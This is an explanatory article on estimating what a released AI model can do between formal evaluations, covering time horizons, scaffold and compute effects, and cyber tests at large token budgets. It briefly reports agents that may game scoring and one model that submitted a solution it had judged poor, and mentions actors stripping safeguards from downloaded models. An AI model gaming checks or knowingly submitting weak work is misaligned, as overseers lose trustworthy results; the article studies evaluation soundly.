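# Estimating what a deployed AI model can do between formal evaluations

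## Why a capability test goes out of date after release

Companies that build large AI models test them around the time of release, as do a few outside organisations. The results inform decisions about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and what protections it needs before public release. The released model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same. But users write better software around the model, train it further for their own purposes and spend more computing power on each problem, so what they can get it to do increasingly differs from what the testers measured. Estimating that current ability from scattered later evidence is a form of nowcasting, the term economists and epidemiologists use for estimating the present value of something whose official measurement is late, rare or incomplete.

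Researchers applied a procedure called recursive self-aggregation to an unmodified copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model that anyone can download. In this procedure, the model writes many attempts at an answer, then repeatedly merges groups of them into improved ones. The model then performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites this as one of several results in which ability rose without any advance in the underlying model. A correct score from the week of release could therefore have described a weaker system than the one people could run later.

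### What the testers hold fixed

A formal evaluation is a planned test of a model on fixed tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To do work with several steps, it needs a scaffold (or "harness"), which is software that gives it tools such as a command line, stores notes for it and returns the result of each action so it can choose the next. A model running in a scaffold is an agent. Testers also set a compute budget, the number of tokens the agent may use on one attempt. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

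Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers try several scaffolds, reword instructions, and check whether a run failed because the problem was too hard or because the model misread the format of a tool's output. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it makes a new model. But it costs little compared with the original training, and outsiders can do it, so researchers group it with tools and scaffolds as a post-training enhancement, which is any technique used after the main training to improve performance.

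A test result applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, budget and effort. The public uses the deployed system, a different combination made up of the released model and whatever scaffold, tools, safeguards and compute its users give it.

### Computing a time horizon

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare across tests. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has proposed a unit that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

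The human side comes first. METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks against the clock, and collected more than 800 timed attempts. The shortest tasks take seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script). Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people nine minutes, and speeding up a financial back-testing tool with custom graphics-chip code took eight hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. Agents then attempted every task about eight times, each attempt counting as a success or a failure, and for each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

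$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the data. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other reliability. Success reaches 80% where *β*(log *h* − log *t*) equals log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms, so the 80% horizon is *h* × e^(−1.39/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, OpenAI's o3, which has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of 22 minutes and roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

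The 50% time horizon, which people often misread, measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

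The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a new scaffold doubles a model's horizon, how much the model has improved depends on where it started.

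METR's best-known chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. This trend compares newer models with older ones, so it should not be used to predict how a model already on the market will change. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and reached a similar conclusion. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A nowcast of one model depends on that model's horizon, where the data are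 weakest. This is less of a problem when the same model is rerun on the same tasks with a better scaffold, because an unlucky choice of tasks then affects both results.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither the main training nor the standard training after it. They sort these gains by what the user adds.

Inference gain comes from spending more compute while the model works on an answer. Besides the Qwen result, they cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompting or narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the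 software's makers. Asset gain comes from something the testers could not obtain. For example, a government might run a model alongside classified weapons protocols, or inside a cyber test range that only it has. The government example is hypothetical, and public examples will probably stay scarce because the secrecy that keeps the asset from testers also hides the gain from the public.

In practice the categories overlap. Recursive self-aggregation uses extra tokens but also needs a program to do the merging, so it could be classed as inference or systems. A cyber agent may succeed both because its scaffold helps it recognise a flaw and because its budget lets it search a lot of code. Measuring these two gains separately and adding them could badly overestimate or underestimate their combined effect.

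Goemans and colleagues also point out that most products companies build on top of models do not meaningfully advance what the models can do. The estimate depends on a few unusually good systems, which the developer may not find before release. Once somebody works out how to build one, the method spreads freely.

They therefore want developers to keep monitoring agent leaderboards, GitHub, preprints and social media after release, and to retest the model when a new technique appears. They want governance to cover system builders, whole organisations, agents and cloud providers as well as models, and they want society to become more resilient. They also want researchers to estimate the current "performance delta between base models and their enhanced states" and forecast how it will change, as early warning that a model may be nearing a dangerous threshold. They expect forecasting to work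 best for inference gain, where regular scaling laws are emerging, and less well for systems gain. They think even today's baseline is difficult to establish for asset gain.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model remains the main constraint, because a scaffold cannot draw out abilities the model lacks and many celebrated demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They largely accept this for the highest level of ability, but reply that as the minimum level of accessible ability rises, more people can reach dangerous outcomes, even if the newest models remain the most capable. That is a fair reply about risk, but it concerns how many people can get a model to perform at a given level rather than how capable the model is. If the objection is right, a nowcast can rely on a thorough release test for a long time, and the large surprises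 will come with new models. Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold or the budget can test this objection.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, began to issue updates between its yearly editions. They note that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Much of that progress came from new models that developers had trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This weakens the idea that ability tracks the size of the training run, but it is evidence about the field as a whole and does not measure how much any one model's abilities changed after release.

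### The quantity to estimate

What a model can do depends on who is using it. A student with a monthly subscription and a free weekend is limited by the company's safeguards, which make the model refuse certain requests. A criminal group with skilled programmers, a large budget and a downloaded copy of a model may have removed its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of asking about absolute capability.

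One can write the quantity as a function:

$$H_{50}(\text{model},\ \text{actor},\ \text{safeguards},\ \text{domain},\ \text{date})$$

A capability test goes out of date because the public stock of scaffolds and techniques keeps growing after release, even though the model's weights do not change. The quantity to estimate is the 50% time horizon that a given kind of actor, with stated money, skill and time, can reach with the model in one field of work on a given day. A formal evaluation measures this for the testing team in the week of the test. A nowcaster estimates it for the same model today, when used by the actor of interest.

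Other measures could replace the horizon, but each has drawbacks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no natural scale with units that always represent the same amount of improvement, and that every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. The choice of tasks alone can affect an estimate more than anything else. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real-world work. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The calculation is Naam's own and the underlying tasks differ, but a gap that large is a reason to name the domain before quoting any figure.

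A nowcast also differs from a forecast of models that do not yet exist, because later results can show how accurate the forecast was. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, against five for its predecessor, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. A nowcast estimates an ability that a released model already has, but there may never be an official figure to check it against, because nobody is required to run METR's test again.

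### The interval between tests

METR estimates that a time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves, then choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but infrastructure failures and task repairs slow them down. Afterwards, software and people flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, several reviewers examine those runs, and the team checks whether the token budget was large enough.

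The delay matters more because METR doesn't measure every model. It has limited capacity, skips some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Its examples of recent models without a measured horizon include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI, so the gaps are not random. New models arrive every few weeks, which leaves a small team little time to retest models it has already measured.

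A test suite can also have too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31. Within weeks the larger suite was barely enough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributed to the suite being nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In June the problem came up in a release decision. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on its capabilities, but could not get one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on background trends and information from Anthropic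 as well as on the tests. The 38 tasks alone only gave evidence of a lower bound on what the model can do.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a newer suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The suite extends the scale but is less precise. Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates and that few of its tasks call for judgment. On one of those few, METR's staff graded evaluations that the models had designed and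 found none good enough to use. Every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above". Grades that coarse can register a year of progress but could easily miss a modest improvement from a new scaffold.

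## The same model in different scaffolds

To find out how much a score depends on the scaffold, researchers run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The differences they find range from undetectable to nearly 30 percentage points, which affects how far a test from release week can be trusted.

### Converting gains into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the enhancements known at the time. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller advance than ten on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement.

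The calculation starts with the scores of a model trained with compute *C*, without and with the enhancement. The next step is to estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to match the higher score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they often had to look for a published case in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. Such a case gives a lower bound on the gain.

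LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold in which the model proposes several next steps, tries them, reflects on what failed and searches the resulting tree for the best path. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so by that measure the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also multiplied the compute for each answer by about 80, because it generated five candidates at each of eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate.

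Where a direct match was missing, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. LATS scored 71, and ReAct, a basic scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 32. The 39-point difference converts to a gain of

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

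The slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from only two models. If the slope were 20, the same 39 points would be equivalent to about a 90-fold increase in compute.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 and some exceeded 20, while the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a usual range of 5 to 30 and notes that some enhancements make each answer up to about 100 times more expensive. The gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. But Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

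A figure can be high just because extra training does little for a particular task. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers had an estimated gain of 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark and 5 on another, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the estimates in this group implausibly high. One of the large models they used for comparison was undertrained for its size, which made the enhancements look stronger than they were. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well.

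The measure is undefined for many scaffolds. A bare model cannot run code or open a web page however much training it receives, so no value of *C′* exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with each other instead, but in 2023 they had little data for this.

They also recommended that developers leave a safety buffer for later enhancements by applying protections some way below the dangerous level of ability. Sizing the buffer requires an estimate of the rate of improvement, which Eli and Joel tried to produce for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessments of advanced models. They had in mind models whose weights are published or stolen, because outsiders can keep enhancing them. They extended the 2023 survey to look for a trend over time, but described the results as "very rough estimates" and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

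One of the main unknowns for Davidson and colleagues was how enhancements combine. Two enhancements that each give a fivefold compute gain would give a 25-fold gain together if their effects multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when both serve the same task. Eli and Joel also wanted experiments that test dangerous capabilities directly, since a compute multiplier averaged over ordinary tasks may not apply to those capabilities.

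### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives the code as it stood before the fix and must change it so that hidden tests pass. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these issues in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of them, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

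Several advantages contribute to the 29-point gap. Scaffolds at the top of the leaderboard typically gave the model more tools or more compute, and many had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of the gap could also come from the model itself, because Anthropic released two versions under the same name, the original and an October 2024 upgrade.

Dated scores for the upgraded model show how quickly gains can come. Anthropic reported 49% with a short prompt and two tools, and predicted that developers would soon do better. Its leaderboard entry is dated 22 October 2024. On 1 November, Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, reported 53% with an open-source agent. By 28 December, that agent was third on the public leaderboard and Anthropic's entry was ninth, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). Sandeep Kumar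 Pani, who developed the 62.2% scaffold, also described it in 2024. If the scaffold used the upgraded model, as its date suggests, the best public score rose 13 points within about ten weeks of the model's release.

Outside testers can also get lower scores from a model than its developer does. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the October version at 38% in its *SWE-bench Verified* results, from a single run. That is 11 points below what Anthropic had already reported, so an estimate of the model's ability based on it would have started too low.

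Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best scores in January 2026 would be 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. They expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% about two years after the best ones. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. A small gap between ordinary and best scores can therefore mean that little work has gone into scaffolds so far.

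Scores with simple scaffolds rose much faster than the forecast. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold whose only tool is a command line. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, the companies' own scores with proprietary scaffolds were only 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. The older GPT-4o had scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, a difference of almost 16 points between two public scaffolds.

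Newer models apparently need less help from the scaffold to find and fix a bug. That reading is less certain because high scores on this benchmark leave less room for any scaffold to improve them, and Epoch AI rates the risk that models saw the solutions in training as high. Epoch AI also concluded that the scaffold matters as much as the model's raw ability. Even on its own *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, scores from before and after February 2026 aren't safe to compare without checking which scaffold version produced them, because the scaffold had a major upgrade that month.

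### Experiments with large effects

The leaderboard history mixes different testers, budgets and levels of effort. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models each worked in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-actor-rater design in which the model takes all three roles, and a planner-then-executor design in which it writes a complete plan before using any tools. The models had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

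Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds. At Level 2 it scored 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. That held at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. At Level 2 the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points at Level 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of 17, so strength alone does not predict the effect. The Anthropic results may have occurred because a scaffold adds little on questions a model can already answer, and a strong model can already answer more of the Level 1 questions.

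Problems with the data make the 28-point gap less certain. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and an editor. Opus gained about as much from one planning scaffold as from the other, so nearly all of its gap lies between ReAct and the planning scaffolds, which differ in tools as well as structure. A fault in Anthropic's interface also crashed many of Opus's runs in the planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

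Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. Starace switched reasoning mode off for every model to save money, contrary to the registered plan, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. GAIA's validation answers are public, so some high scores may partly reflect memorized answers.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied cost as well as accuracy for 18 models, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually runs each model in both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this to two years of progress, because the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year. After they controlled for cost and benchmark, the scaffold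 explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

That ranking depends on their reference point, a general scaffold in which the model must write Python code for every action, including a web search. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well on other tasks. On GAIA, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

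Even if the best achievable score stays the same, a hundredfold saving could let a hobbyist with a small budget do tasks they couldn't afford before. A nowcast for a particular kind of actor therefore has to track the cost of a result as well as the highest score.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger AI models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. Four benchmarks tested the weaker models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers, tried its scaffold on them and revised it over several rounds. A human then ran the finished scaffold on the full test. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing the model's weights. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was stronger to begin with, gained less.

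The best scaffolds handled much of the task outside the model. They classified each question by type, solved parts of it with ordinary code and enforced a strict answer format. On one of the benchmarks, the builders found rules that could produce the answers. The deployed system really does improve, but the gain should be smaller on work that nobody can reduce to rules. A new model's release can also make an older model more capable, if people use the new model to write better scaffolds for the old one. This matters most for downloaded models without safeguards, because their users may not have equally unrestricted access to the newer model.

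### Experiments with small effects

METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model generate several possible actions, rate them and carry out only the best. Companies have put far more engineering work into commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and critics wondered whether these would give longer horizons.

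In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. It used bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets of tasks at random from the results and recomputing both horizons for each set. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favoured Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

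METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the products. Staff read transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold, and rescored correct answers that had failed because of a stray space or line break. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the horizon. METR's connection between the products and its test system remained somewhat rough, and the note's author thought that small changes, such as prompts against giving up early, might moderately improve the products' performance. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, which was made for the Codex scaffold, might also do better there than GPT-5, but the author doubted that it would more than double the horizon. The test was also imprecise enough that it could have missed a modest advantage.

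In a larger experiment, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and repeating the same run also altered 13%. None of the three scaffolds led consistently across the models.

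They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 447 tasks, which gave more precise estimates. In eight of the twelve comparisons of two scaffolds running the same model, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though the first is a full commercial product and the second gives the model only one tool.

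A scaffold that is no better on average can still do much better or worse with a particular model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and the advantage appeared in both runs.

Liu and Han also cite a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold. The later releases did not score significantly higher, and they used nearly twice as many tokens. For this product, the measured ability was not out of date after months of new features.

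In other 2026 experiments on coding and AI research, competent general scaffolds also tended to score similarly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold's share corresponds to a standard deviation between scaffolds of less than 3 percentage points. The model's share is also small, which suggests that these three models were similar in strength, so the comparison doesn't show whether scaffolds or models matter more in general. Token use varied more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

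*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers long tasks in AI research and development, which are closer to the work that worries METR. Three models attempted each task three times in Claude Code, OpenCode and their own makers' scaffolds. When only the best of the three attempts counted, the largest difference between scaffolds for any model was 0.035 on the benchmark's scale. Average scores differed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code. A better scaffold here mostly made success more consistent, which would make little difference to an actor who can make several attempts.

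### Why the results disagree

The quality of the starting scaffold probably explains more than anything else. METR chose scaffolds it already knew worked well. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues started from a deliberately plain scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues started from a general one that was poorly suited to some tasks.

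A bad adapter between the scaffold and the benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. If the release tester makes a similar error, fixing it later will look like a large gain in ability. If the tester fixes such faults first, as METR tries to do, the original measurement already includes much of that gain.

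Tuning a scaffold to the benchmark also widens the gap. The builders in the theory-of-mind experiment practised on questions from the same four benchmarks, and the top scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified contained instructions written for that kind of task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a worse case, in which researchers found that an official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test questions. Scores from such scaffolds can overstate what a model will do on new work. But a criminal group or a company may spend months adapting a scaffold to one job, and for that job the score from a specialised scaffold could be more relevant.

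The effect of a scaffold depends on the type of task because scaffolds differ in what they let the model do. A command line is enough for much of software engineering, while the choice of web tools can matter on GAIA. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tests agents on early drug research. Pi beat Claude Code by 4.4 points on the Claude models they shared and beat Codex by 5.5 points on the GPT models. Upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Pi added 4.6 points, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as that model upgrade. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which covers biology, chemistry, materials and physics, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex. Whether switching scaffolds helped depended on the model and the discipline. A correction measured on coding tasks therefore should not be applied to biology.

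METR's tests also don't include a human user. Engineers who use Claude Code or Codex often check the work partway through and redirect it, whereas METR's agents work alone. In some runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a plan, and submitted it anyway. A human would probably have stepped in. METR's result is good evidence of autonomous ability, but weak evidence of how much more a skilled person can achieve with one of these products.

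Some reported differences between scaffolds may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o's success rate moved by 0.267, or four tasks out of fifteen, when only the scaffold changed. The estimated noise in a single trial was two tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Choosing the best of many public scores makes the problem worse, because the top score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability.

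For autonomous coding, then, a release test in a competent scaffold needs only a small average correction for later scaffolds, perhaps a few percentage points. The uncertainty range should extend further up than down, because a determined user will look for the scaffold that best suits the model, and some pairings do add 14 points. A test in a plain or poorly connected scaffold needs a much larger correction. To find a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result. Retesting the winning combination on new tasks would remove much of the luck from that result.

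### How far published evaluations lag behind

A nowcaster who cannot run these tests may turn to the academic literature, where scores are often out of date by the time they are published. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with GPT-5 set at 150, to measure how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time of testing.

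Across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median was only 3.52 points in the 746 of these papers that stated when the evaluation took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for the rest, and if an estimate was too late, models released after the evaluation would be counted as available, which would inflate the gap. Researchers who record their dates may also be quicker to test new models. Both medians show a lag, but its typical size is much less certain than one would expect from such a large sample.

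The index compares models, so it misses any lag in scaffolds. A paper that tested the newest model in an outdated scaffold would show no gap. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply a series of losses to illustrate how missing tools, scaffolding and reasoning might compound, which leaves about 12% of the best system's performance. They caution that the losses can interact and that four of the factors also involve a change of model. The scaffolding factor, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it cannot be used to correct for the scaffold alone.

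Readers often lack the details they need to make their own correction. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave an evaluation date, and only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. About half of the abstracts nevertheless contained conclusions about "AI" in general. If a paper reports that a model failed a task but does not name the scaffold, the failure is weak evidence about what the same model can do today. A success is more useful if the scoring was sound, because it sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and later scaffolds can raise that bound but not lower it.

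## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests at larger compute budgets

A user can improve a model's results without changing the scaffold by paying for more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, measured this effect on hacking tasks and found that its estimates depended heavily on the token limit it set for the agent.

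AISI uses a suite of self-contained hacking exercises to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. The standard test allows 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that under this limit Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and that by February 2026 the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI acknowledged that the limit understates what models can do. It kept the limit so that it could compare models released at different times, and because the newest ones solved so much without it that horizons became "impossible to calculate". METR had similar trouble measuring the strongest models with its own tasks. Capped tests are useful for following a trend, but not for estimating what a well-funded user can do today.

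### Fifty million tokens per attempt

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations of AI models, published results from tests with much higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns, or steps, at Irregular. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which typically replaces older material with a summary to help an agent keep track of a long history.

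Extra budget rarely helped agents before about November 2025, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. Models from then onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve them.

The average AISI run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. These sums are small for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Testers have more reason to keep the budget low because they have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, and do so again for every new model.

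AISI had enough runs to show that success rose with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model.

### From two hours to fourteen

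AISI followed this with a study of several fields, which it summarised in July in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. It treats capability as a curve over compute instead of a single score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper on the same work, define the curve as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

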